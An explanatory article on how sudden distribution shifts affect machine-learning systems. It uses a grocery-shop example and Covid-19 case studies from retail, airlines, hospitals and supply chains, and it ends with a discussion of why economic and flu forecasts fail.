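# Testing AI systems against sudden, large changes in their environment

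## What is a distribution shift, and what makes one sudden?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To catch fraudulent payments, for instance, developers collect past payments instead of writing rules, and a program finds patterns that it can apply to new ones. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old. The resemblance can fade over years as tastes and prices change, or disappear within days, as it did when Covid-19 arrived. To find out in advance how a system would perform after a sudden, large change, testers deliberately make sharp changes to its conditions and count the errors.

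Suppose a grocery shop takes online orders, and when a worker collects the goods an hour later, some are missing. To warn customers in advance, the shop builds a *model*, a program that takes facts about an item (the inputs, such as what it is and how long ago it last sold) and predicts the outcome, in stock or missing. During *training*, the program adjusts itself to thousands of past orders for which the shop knows both the inputs and the outcome. For *testing*, the developers hold back some past orders from training, have the model predict their outcomes, and compare the predictions with what the workers found. *Deployment* is live use. A deployed model has only the inputs to go on, as *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) points out, and the true outcome arrives later or never. The *label delay* is the time between making a prediction and learning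 whether it was right. It is about an hour for the shop but can be years for a lender predicting whether a borrower will repay.

The held-back orders come from the same months as the training orders. A good test score therefore shows that the model can handle similar orders.

A *distribution* describes how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. Suppose the only input to the shop's model is the kind of item a customer wants. Pasta makes up 80% of orders and is in stock 95% of the time; fresh herbs make up the other 20% and are in stock 70% of the time. The four combinations are then pasta in stock (76% of all orders), pasta missing (4%), herbs in stock (14%) and herbs missing (6%). The model does best by always predicting "in stock", which is right for 90% of orders. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution in the training data and the distribution in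 use.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations that can occur under it. If herbs become more popular, the shop's old records still contain plenty of herb orders to learn from. But if the government starts rationing pasta, "in stock, but only one packet each" becomes possible for the first time, and no amount of old data includes it. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, treat the appearance of a new outcome as a special case of drift, in which a probability rises from zero. Their example is a business that predicts which option a visitor to a web page will choose, and then adds an option.

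### What can change

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still leads to the same outcomes as before. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) Suppose herbs rise from 20% to 50% of the shop's orders. Pasta is still in stock 95% of the time and herbs 70%, so nothing the model learned has become false. Its accuracy still drops to 82.5% because the harder cases are now more common, and no other rule would do better. A flawed model also makes mistakes on rare inputs that barely affect its test score but matter more once those inputs become common. For this reason, covariate shift can hurt any classifier short of the ideal one, according to *Shift Happens* (2021).

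*Concept shift* is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so that the same input now leads to a different outcome. Customers order the same mix of products as before, but a mill burns down and pasta is in stock only 40% of the time. The model still predicts "in stock" and is right for 46% of orders. Retraining would teach it to predict "missing" for pasta, raising its accuracy to 62%. It can't recover the rest of the lost accuracy because pasta has become harder to predict. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a medical case in which a hazy patch on a chest X-ray that was once labeled "bacterial pneumonia" might, after 2020, mean Covid-19.

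A run on herbs is easier to notice than the shift caused by the mill fire, because the shop can see it in the orders alone. After the fire, the orders look exactly as they did before, and the shop can detect the change only from the workers' reports of empty shelves.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, while the inputs each outcome tends to produce stay the same. The idea suits cases where the outcome causes the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diseases causing symptoms. In the shop, a missing item causes a gap in sales. Suppose 10% of all items are missing, and 90% of missing items have gone three hours without a sale, compared with 20% of items in stock. An item with no sales in three hours is then missing with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one in three, so the model should predict "in stock". If a drivers' strike raises the share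 of missing items to 40%, that probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or three in four.

So label shift usually changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes too, which makes it a kind of concept shift, but one that is unusually easy to correct. If the shop knows the new share of missing items, it can correct every prediction by Bayes' theorem without retraining. The odds that any item is missing have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so the shop multiplies each old prediction's odds by six. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes one of several methods for estimating the new share from a deployed model's own predictions. Concept shift in general has no such shortcut, because the relationship has changed in an unknown way.

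Real events rarely involve only one type of shift. Panic buying, for example, changes both what shoppers order and what is left on the shelf. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), some use "concept shift" for a changed relationship and others for any abrupt change.

### Size, breadth and return

Webb and colleagues complained that most descriptions of drift were informal, and proposed measuring it. They define the size of a drift as the distance between the distributions before and after it. They leave the choice of distance open, but their own experiments use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). By that measure, the run on herbs has a size of about 0.23 and the mill fire about 0.41.

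The size of a shift doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt the model's accuracy, though. If customers stop ordering herbs altogether, the shift measures about 0.32, more than the run on herbs, yet accuracy rises to 95%. Finding out how bad a change will be requires running the model on it.

Breadth is the number of inputs that change together. A price rise on one brand of pasta changes one input, while panic buying can change several in the same week, including when people shop, how much they buy, the time between sales and the delivery schedule. The training data may include busy Saturdays and late deliveries but never both at once, so a combination of familiar values can be absent from the data. This is one reason why tests that change a single factor at a time can mislead. Webb and colleagues also measure a related quantity, the share of cases for which the relationship between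 inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a new type of fraud may appear while every older type remains as predictable as before.

Shifts also differ in whether they are temporary or permanent. Online shops see very unusual sales on Cyber Monday, a one-day discount event after Thanksgiving, and ordinary sales the next day. Webb and colleagues call this a blip, and note that a system that adapts to it may lose accuracy afterwards if it can't restore the old model. Keeping the old model is a mistake if the change is permanent, but nobody may know at the time whether it is.

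### How fast is sudden?

The remaining property is speed, which researchers define differently. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, give each drift a width, the stretch of data between its start and its end, and call it abrupt when the width is zero. Webb and colleagues allow an abrupt drift to take some time, up to a maximum that depends on the data. They give a market crash as an example of abrupt drift and a recession as an example of slower drift.

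For testing, it makes sense to set the maximum duration of a sudden shift at the time it takes to check and correct the system. A *sudden shift* is then a large distribution shift that finishes before anyone can check or retrain the system, and *gradual drift* is a shift made of steps small enough to allow checking or retraining between them. The same event can therefore be sudden for one system and gradual for another that can be checked and corrected faster.

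Suppose pasta becomes scarce over eleven days, with availability falling five percentage points a day from 95% to 40%. One shop retrains its model every night on that day's orders. Its estimate of availability is at most five points off each morning, so for this shop the shortage is gradual drift. A second shop retrains once a month and may still be using its old model after the full 55-point drop. A third retrains every night, but on the last 90 days of orders. After the eleventh day, pasta is still in stock about 91% of the time in its training data, because 79 of the 90 days come from before the shortage. Its estimate is therefore about 51 points too high, almost as large an error as the second shop's, even though it retrains thirty times as often.

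The first shop's method also has a drawback. A single day brings few orders, so a model trained only on them will fit noise. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the same trade-off in drift-detection software, where collecting more data before raising an alarm makes the alarm more reliable but delays it.

Label delay makes shifts harder to correct. None of the shops could correct anything without the workers' reports. If a lender's borrowers suddenly start to default, retraining its model won't help until there are records of those defaults to train on. The lender can watch the inputs for signs of change, but this fails when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes and the inputs still look normal.

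### The usual classification

Researchers who study data streams (data that arrive continuously, in time order) commonly sort drift into four patterns. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) contains an early version of this classification, and the survey by Gama and colleagues made it standard.

| Pattern | How the data change | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | One distribution replaces another at a point in time | The pasta supplier goes bankrupt overnight |
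| Incremental | The distribution moves through many intermediate states | The supplier delivers slightly less each month |
| Gradual | Old and new alternate, and the new becomes more frequent | A less reliable supplier delivers on some days, then most, then all |
| Recurring | An earlier distribution comes back | Baking goods run short every December |

Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference between sudden and incremental drift with a sensor in a chemical plant. The drift is sudden if engineers replace the sensor with one that has a different calibration, and incremental if the sensor slowly wears out. A single freak reading is an outlier, not drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives Covid-19's effect on consumer behaviour as an example of sudden drift.

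"Gradual" has a narrower meaning in this table than in ordinary use. Someone planning tests mostly cares whether there is time to react between steps, and in that broader sense incremental drift is gradual too. The categories also don't depend on the size of the change. If a supplier changes the label on a packet, the drift is sudden but probably harmless.

### The 2021 call for "wild" shifts

Research on data streams is largely about detecting changes and adapting to them. AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, added the requirement that systems also work reliably while the change is happening. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is an influential research agenda that set out this requirement. One of its motivating cases was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions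 and to one another, and shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

They asked for benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones. They cited a 2004 book on financial markets by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson for this contrast. Whether a shift is wild depends on the model as well as the world, so a benchmark stops being wild once models cope with it. They also proposed simulated environments with "qualitatively distinct random shocks that irreversibly shape the environment's future evolution".

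The idea of changing the rules partway through already existed. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021), published a few months earlier, studies game-playing programs that encounter unfamiliar house rules. In *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world, the blue key at some point replaces the yellow key as the one that opens the door.

Later benchmarks include parts of the proposal, though their designers may not have had it in mind. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test for robots, includes 20 kinds of shift that begin after the robot has started its task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) secretly altered computer environments so that a strategy that had worked now failed, though the task could still be solved. On their largest set of tasks, the average success rate of seven language models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. That drop is wild by the 2021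 standard, but partly because the researchers kept only changes that defeated a known solution, and each change broke a single assumption.

Shocks that hit a whole simulated economy are rarer. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has language models run online shops through a year of storms and supply failures, but the same events happen on the same dates in every run. The closest match is probably *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates a software company for 500 days. Customers' tastes drift, the economy changes, and a competitor's advances keep raising customers' expectations. When the designers removed the competitor, the model they tried did much better, so the changing conditions account for a good part of the difficulty. However, a system can score well without adapting well. A rule with fixed prices, whose settings the designers had tuned on the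 simulation, finished with $15.8 million, ahead of the best language model's $12.6 million.

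## What happened to working AI systems when Covid-19 arrived?

Covid-19 changed shopping, travel and medicine within weeks in early 2020, while models trained on older data were in daily use. Masks hid faces from recognition software, and economic forecasts were badly wrong. Researchers or the companies themselves measured how several other systems performed before and after the pandemic began. Some of these models became useless and others performed as well as before, occasionally on the same data.

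### Same inputs, different outcomes

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, runs a real version of the shop's model. Its workers collect orders from other companies' stores, and the model predicts whether they will find each item on the shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the company's measure of items found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. Customers were emptying shelves of toilet paper, which they used to buy only occasionally, and of wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. The same product was now much less likely to be in stock at the same store, which is concept shift. Orders also moved towards the scarce products, which changed the mix of inputs to the model.

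The 61% is hard to interpret because Vanian describes the measure both as a count of the items found and as a score for the model's predictions. If it is a count, some of the fall comes from emptier shelves, and even a perfect model could have prevented that part only by hiding the missing products from customers.

Instacart's engineers began training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, which gave them fewer but more recent examples. They also retuned the model's settings and updated its predictions for hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours. By early June the measure was back to about 85%, though Vanian's report doesn't separate the effect of these changes from that of stores restocking.

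Retraining still takes time, because the model needs examples of the new conditions. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* describes a quicker adjustment. Instacart's model estimates the probability that each item is in stock, and a threshold determines which items customers can order. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model still gives toilet paper a 70% chance, although workers now find it only 30% of the time. Raising the threshold for paper goods to 80% takes toilet paper off sale at once, without retraining. The company can set separate thresholds for each retailer, location and category. A higher threshold also hides some products that are on the shelf. This kind of adjustment is a *fallback*, something a system does when it can't rely on its model.

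*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) reports a worse result at a large airline, where a model helped to price optional extras by predicting whether a customer would buy one. The model was scored by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. A perfect model scores 1. The airline's model, trained on bookings from March to December 2019, fell from 0.75 in training to 0.50 in use, which is no better than random guessing.

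Part of the change was visible in the bookings alone. Customers booked closer to departure, took shorter flights, and more often travelled alone and one way. Garg and colleagues found these differences with a method that searches new bookings for groups that would have been unusual before the pandemic. To look for concept shift, however, they needed records of what people bought during the pandemic. They trained a second method partly on bookings from March to August 2020, applied it to September's, and found that the chance of a purchase had changed too. An airline that waited for this evidence would have used a broken model for half a year. Garg and colleagues suggested several repairs, including weighting the shifted bookings differently in training and falling back on rules written by experts, but left testing them for later work.

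### A different mix of patients

In the spring of 2020, hospitals postponed planned operations to free beds and staff. At a university hospital in Munich, the patients who still had surgery were older and sicker than before, and the share of emergency cases rose from 18.0% to 22.8%. This change is mainly covariate shift, because a frail 80-year-old having an emergency operation probably faced about the same risk as in 2019.

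Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, built models that use information known before an operation to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Their data covered 107,468 patients treated at one hospital from June 2014 to March 2020. One model used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC fell from 0.951 on held-back patients from before the pandemic to 0.914 on patients from April and May 2020. Without retraining, it recovered to 0.931 over the summer and 0.944 in the second wave, as the hospital's work returned to normal.

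AUC can make such a model look better than it is in practice, because only about 1% of patients die, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. At the threshold Andonov and colleagues chose, the model wrongly flagged 10.6% of survivors, up from 7.3%, and still caught about three quarters of the deaths. The evidence is thin, though, because only 22 patients died in those two months, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC (0.871 to 0.957) includes the old score.

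The team also retrained the models with patients from April and May 2020 added to the training data, then tested them on patients from June to September. The new XGBoost model scored 0.907, against 0.931 for the old one. A neural network did much worse, at 0.747 against 0.907. Andonov and colleagues concluded that retraining too early can do harm when a change is temporary, and suggested running the old and new models side by side for a while.

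Their advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Patients from the first wave made up 2% of the data for the retrained models. The new neural network also scored worse than the old one (0.877 against 0.942) on held-back patients, but nearly all of them came from before the pandemic. A poor training run would explain the lower score at least as well as misleading pandemic data would.

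In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (2024), Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, largely the same team, tested whether developers could have made the models sturdier beforehand. They used software that builds models automatically to produce 269 models of six types from 102,666 operations between June 2014 and December 2019. The average AUC fell from 0.92 for patients from January to March 2020 to 0.87 for those from April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Random guessing would score about 0.01 on this measure.

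The team then built 380 more models using three precautions:

- giving older patients less weight in training
- training only on the last six months of 2019
- putting the numerical inputs on a common scale

None of them prevented the decline. The first two are remedies for gradual drift, where recent data resemble the near future, but here even the most recent data predated the pandemic.

The fall from 0.22 to 0.07 probably overstates the damage. The same models averaged only 0.12 on held-back patients from 2014 to 2019, so early 2020 was an unusually favourable baseline. The large number of models adds little certainty, because Kagerbauer and colleagues graded all of them on the same 22 deaths. They also saw a sign of concept shift, since the models that did best before the pandemic relied on different inputs from those that did best during it. But with so few deaths, chance could easily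 determine which model comes first.

### A different workload

A model can stay accurate and still cause trouble if it flags more cases than people can act on. Many American hospitals use software from the medical-records company Epic to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted these warnings before and after each hospital system's first Covid-19 case.

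Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen 35% to 6,634, while alerts had risen 43% to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later.

Cancelled operations explain part of the increase in the share. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise comes from additional alerts, as expected if the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures don't show that the model got worse. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed many of their responses around bacterial sepsis, while Covid-19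 is a viral disease.

The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. A test that measures only accuracy would miss this kind of failure, so testers would also have to compare the number of alerts with the number staff can handle.

### One shock, eight different results

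*Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, applying the same method to eight tasks in one supply-chain dataset. Each task is to fill in a field of a business order, such as the payment terms or the supplying plant.

Lee looked at how well the models' predictions conveyed uncertainty. A model that predicts a number can give an interval, such as delivery in three to six days. A model that predicts a category, as Lee's do, can give a set, such as "standard or express shipping". *Coverage* is the share of cases where the interval or set contains the true answer.

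*Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing the size of the sets to reach a target coverage, which Lee set at 90%. The developers take past orders that they kept out of training. For each one, they add up the model's probabilities from the most likely option down to and including the true one. Suppose the model gives an order a 60% probability of standard shipping, 25% of express, 10% of freight and 5% of collection. If the order went by express, its total is 85%. The developers then find the level that 90% of the totals don't exceed. If that level is also 85%, the set for each new order takes in options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 85%. About 90% of the sets will contain the true option if the new orders resemble the past ones.

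In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated the size of the prediction sets on half of the orders from February to July, and checked them on the other half. Coverage on that second half was close to 90% or above on nearly every task. On orders after July 2020, it fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. (The January 2026 draft gave the largest fall as 86.7 points, which Lee revised for the published version.) In a trial run on orders from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points, so something unusual happened in 2020. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, but the sets had already been adjusted to its first five months, so the collapse came from changes after that.

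According to Lee, the values of the most important inputs in the later orders hardly overlapped with those in the training data. In the terms used for the grocery shop, the support had changed, because the later orders included customers and products that were not in the training data. Yet this did little harm on some tasks.

Lee proposes reliance on a single input as the explanation. Lee used a technique called SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's predictions among its inputs, to calculate the share that went to the input with the most credit before the shift. The table compares this share with the loss of coverage, where a negative figure means that coverage rose. LightGBM and CatBoost, like XGBoost, are programs that build models out of decision trees.

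| Field to predict | Largest input's share in LightGBM | Coverage lost by LightGBM (points) | Coverage lost by CatBoost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54% | 77.1 | −5.3 |
| Shipping conditions | 51% | 71.6 | 1.1 |
| Sales group | 47% | 71.2 | 14.5 |
| Shipping point | 49% | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 29% | 11.3 | −0.4 |
| Plant | 24% | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 24% | 8.5 | −1.5 |
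| Sales office | 43% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

For LightGBM the pattern is fairly clear. The four tasks with the largest shares lost the most coverage, and the rank correlation between share and loss is 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. The January draft identified the order's document number as the main input for predicting shipping conditions. A model that relies on such a number has little useful information when every number is new. This can't fully explain the loss, though, because order numbers are always new, and the models had coped with that in 2019.

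Sales office is the exception, with a large share and no loss. Lee argues that its main input was stable because 61% of the input's values appeared in both periods. But according to another measurement in the same paper, that input changed completely. The January draft also offers a simpler explanation for robust tasks in general: one category is so common that always predicting it works whatever happens to the inputs.

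The CatBoost results suggest that the data alone did not cause the losses. On shipping conditions, CatBoost lost 1.1 percentage points, compared with 71.6 for LightGBM, but on shipping points it did far worse. Each CatBoost figure comes from a single training run, which can mislead, while the LightGBM figures are averages over 50 runs. On shipping points, at least half of the 50 LightGBM models kept their coverage at about 90%, but enough others collapsed to lower the average to 72.7%. The 50 models differed only in the random numbers the training software used. A team could therefore have tested one version, found it robust, and then deployed a fragile one after a routine retraining.

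A team that monitored only the failing models' confidence or accuracy would have thought that things were improving. As coverage on shipping conditions collapsed, the average prediction set shrank from seven categories to three, which made the model look more certain. The accuracy of its single best guess also rose by 11.9 points, which can happen when more of the new orders fall into common categories.

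Prediction sets also need to be small enough to be useful. Lee tried a variant of conformal prediction that, in fewer runs, cut the loss of coverage on sales groups from 73.5 points to 10.4. But its average set contained 232 of the 459 possible groups, which is of little use to someone who has to pick one.

### What retraining achieved, and what eight tasks can show

Lee also retrained the shipping-conditions model on different schedules from February to December 2020. Without retraining, its average coverage was 22.2%. Retraining every six months raised this to 27.0%, and every three months to 41.1%. Monthly retraining gave 32.0%, and coverage was as low as 0.6% in one month. Lee suspects that the monthly models fitted noise, but the difference between monthly and quarterly retraining could easily be due to chance.

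Even the quarterly gain of 18.9 points is uncertain. Its p-value, corrected for the number of comparisons, is 0.11, so a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in nine if retraining had no effect. The best schedule still left coverage at less than half of its 90% target. On sales offices, coverage stayed at about 99.8% whatever the schedule, so retraining would have been wasted effort.

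Eight tasks are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent, because they come from one dataset and share most of their inputs. Lee added eight other datasets, and the correlation between reliance on one input and lost coverage remained high, at 0.85 across all sixteen. But four of the added datasets were controls with no shift, so there was no reason to expect those models to fail. In the other four, two models lost more than 15 points. Lee's proposed warning level, a share above 40% for one input, flagged only one of them.

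How well reliance on one input warns of failure also depends on the type of model. In a neural network trained to predict sales groups, the largest input had a share of only 28%, yet coverage fell by 78 points. Checking for reliance on one input before deployment takes little effort and could expose a weakness in models like LightGBM, but a low share does not prove that a model is safe.

Knowing the type of shift would not have helped much in predicting the damage. Lee found covariate shift in all eight tasks and signs of concept shift in four. The tasks with mainly covariate shift included payment terms and sales groups, which lost more than 70 points, and sales office, which lost nothing.

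### Models that held up

Doctors order blood cultures to check for bacteria in a patient's blood. Most come back negative, so a team in Amsterdam built a model that predicts the result from age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory tests, to help doctors avoid unnecessary cultures. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran the model in the background for 3,035 emergency visits between October 2021 and September 2022, without showing doctors its predictions. In 10.8% of these visits the patient had Covid-19, a disease absent from the training data.

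The model's AUC averaged 0.78, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in its earlier tests. The team plotted the model's monthly scores on control charts, which mark how far a figure normally varies. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its normal range during the year, but the model's scores never did. One possible reason is that the model relies on measurements of the body, such as temperature and white blood cell count, which may depend less on hospital routines than the number of consultations before surgery does.

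This was a milder test than the spring of 2020, since the hospital had already had a year and a half to adapt. A moderate drop might also not show up in the charts, because with about 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUC varied between 0.68 and 0.86 by chance alone.

A model for lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, also did well. It uses facts known at diagnosis to predict whether a patient will die within a year. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.840 on patients from a later period than its training data, and that its predicted risks matched the actual death rates without adjustment.

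As in the grocery shop, the size of a change in the data can be a poor guide to how much performance changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) used a classifier for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after Covid-19 appeared. According to the summary in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (2026), signs of drift in the images and in the classifier's outputs could change differently from its overall performance.

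### Do published cases over-represent failures?

Published accounts probably overstate how often AI systems failed. Instacart's model made the news because its performance fell, while a company whose model kept working through March 2020 had nothing newsworthy to report. Researchers also tend to look for problems where they expect them. Schinkel and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies of performance drift and found that most retrained models and measured the improvement without first establishing whether performance had dropped.

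The evidence is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because companies have little reason to advertise that their software broke. The airline that Garg and colleagues studied, for example, remains anonymous.

Samples that someone chose before knowing the results are more informative. Lee reported on all eight tasks. With LightGBM, performance collapsed on three, fell by an average of between 8 and 19 points on four, and was unaffected on one. The other such sample is a survey that the Bank of England carried out in August 2020 and described in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The Bank received 32 replies but left out the six from insurers because they were too few to represent their industry. The remaining 26 were from banks that held about 88% of all UK bank assets. About 35% of these banks, or roughly nine, reported that the pandemic had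 made their models perform worse.

That figure is the closest thing to a failure rate, but it counts banks, not models. A bank with one struggling model among dozens could give the same answer as a bank whose models had all failed, and the survey distinguished only between small and large effects. The survey may also have come too early for some models. Because of label delay, a lender could not yet know in August 2020 whether its model had misjudged the borrowers it approved that spring.

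## Why do forecasts fail when an economy, a market or an epidemic changes course?

Unlike lenders, economic forecasters usually learn whether they were right within a month or a quarter, when the next official figure appears, so they have a long record of failures to study. Hendry and Mizon (2012) point out that most central banks rely heavily on structural models, which represent how the parts of an economy affect one another, and that almost none of these models forecast the 2008 financial crisis.

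David Hendry, an economist at Oxford, has worked since the 1990s with Michael Clements, Jennifer Castle, Grayham Mizon and others on a theory of why forecasts fail in these situations. They argue that the main cause of systematic failure is a *location shift*, an unexpected change in the long-run average of a series. Even a model that describes the past perfectly can fail after a location shift, because its formula still contains the old average.

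### Forecasts that keep returning to the old average

Suppose the grocery shop takes 100 orders in an average week. The effects of a busy or quiet week fade gradually, so the shop's model assumes that half of any gap from the average closes each week:

forecast = 100 + 0.5 × (last week's orders − 100)

Then a rival opens next door, and orders drop to 60 and stay there.

| Week | Actual orders | Model | Same as last week | Model plus its latest error |
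|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The drop | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One week later | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Two weeks later | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Three weeks later | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

None of the methods predicts the drop. Afterwards the model forecasts 80 every week, which is 20 too high, because its formula always puts the next week's orders halfway between last week's and 100. The "same as last week" forecast is correct from the week after the drop. The last column shows *intercept correction*, in which forecasters add the model's most recent error to its next forecast. This makes the first forecast after the drop too low, but later ones are correct.

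This is a concept shift, because a week with 60 orders used to be followed by a week with about 80 and is now followed by another with 60.

Other changes cause less systematic error. If gaps began to close by a tenth each week instead of half, but the average stayed at 100, the model's forecasts would be too high in some weeks and too low in others, and the errors would still average zero. Leaving out a relevant factor also makes forecasts less precise without pushing them all in one direction, as long as that factor's average doesn't change.

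The average can also move indirectly. The shop's formula is the same as 50 + 0.5 × last week's orders. Suppose the 50 stays the same, but customers become less loyal and the share of last week's orders that carries over falls from a half to a sixth. The average then drops from 100 to 60, because 50 + 60/6 = 60. Castle, Doornik and Hendry call this an induced shift in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (2024).

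A change in a long-run trend also causes systematic forecast errors when a model keeps projecting the old average or trend. The Economics Observatory illustrates these errors with five-year forecasts of British productivity.

The theory also implies that forecasts should stay accurate through a crisis if the relevant average doesn't change. When British output fell by about 6% in 2008–09, standard models forecast it badly, but they did well at forecasting unemployment, which rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Those models linked unemployment to the gap between interest rates and growth. Both fell at the same time, so their effects on the gap probably cancelled out.

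### What adaptive forecasts cost in calm times

"Same as last week" copes well with a change of course, but people use other methods because it treats every random fluctuation as permanent. As long as the shop's average stays at 100 and the model is correct, the typical error of "same as last week" (the root mean square) is about 15% larger than the model's. If orders drop to 60 for a single week and then return to 100, "same as last week" is wrong by 40 in the week of the recovery, while the model is wrong by only 20.

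Castle and her co-authors found a strange example of the same trade-off in Britain's monthly output during Covid-19. They fitted two models to data from January 2019 to December 2020, which included the country's largest recorded fall in output. The simple model, like the shop's, predicted each month from the month before. The other added seven terms that a computer search had chosen to account for the sudden drops and recoveries. It fitted the past far better, but when they forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022, it did very badly and the simple model did well.

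The simple model forecast well because it had fitted the past so poorly. Suppose the shop refits its model on ten weeks with 100 orders followed by ten weeks with 60. The best-fitting line then forecasts 96 orders after a week with 100, and 60 after a week with 60. The location shift in the training data has made the model forecast roughly the same number of orders as last week. The elaborate model's extra terms removed this accidental protection. Castle and colleagues mention overfitting and bad luck as possible reasons for the elaborate model's failure, but suspect that the lockdowns changed how each month's output depended on the previous month's, which the extra terms didn't capture. Their remedy is to let that dependence change at the same dates as the average.

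A model's good fit to the last crisis is weak evidence that it will forecast the next one well, at least if the fit comes from terms that describe only the last crisis.

### When people change their behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a different reason to distrust old relationships, now called the *Lucas critique*. People base their decisions partly on what they expect a government to do, so their behaviour changes when policy does. For example, past data may show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. But a government that raised inflation to create jobs would probably create fewer than it hoped, because workers and companies would come to expect higher prices and adjust wages to match.

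Hendry doubts that changed reactions explain most forecast failures. If people react differently but the averages stay the same, forecast errors still average zero. However, changed reactions and shifted averages often occur together. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, argue that most major policy changes involve location shifts, which are changes in these averages. They also note that a failed forecast doesn't necessarily discredit the model behind it.

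Behaviour can change without any new policy, as Google found in 2009. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates took about a day, while the official figures took one to two weeks. To build the model, Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with official data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

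A new strain of flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured the first wave by adding up how far each week's share of visits for flu-like illness exceeded its normal level. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the official data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, which the wave hit hard, the figures were 55.5 and 1.3.

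Staff at Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, looked for the cause. About 48% of the searches in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis or the common misspelling "pnumonia". *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that people made fewer of these searches during the pandemic than the level of illness suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures. The season may also have mattered, since people may search differently when they fall ill in spring. Part of the gap may come from the official data, because worried people went to the doctor with milder symptoms than usual.

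Correlation was a poor way to judge Google's estimates. Cook and colleagues found that the correlation with official figures fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 in the first wave. For nearly the same months, Olson and colleagues calculated an R² of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, though Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media coverage. Even a correlation of 0.95 would not show that the estimates were accurate, because correlation measures only how closely two series rise and fall together. In New York City the R² was 0.78, yet Google's estimate rose by only about 0.05 points for each one-point rise in the official figure.

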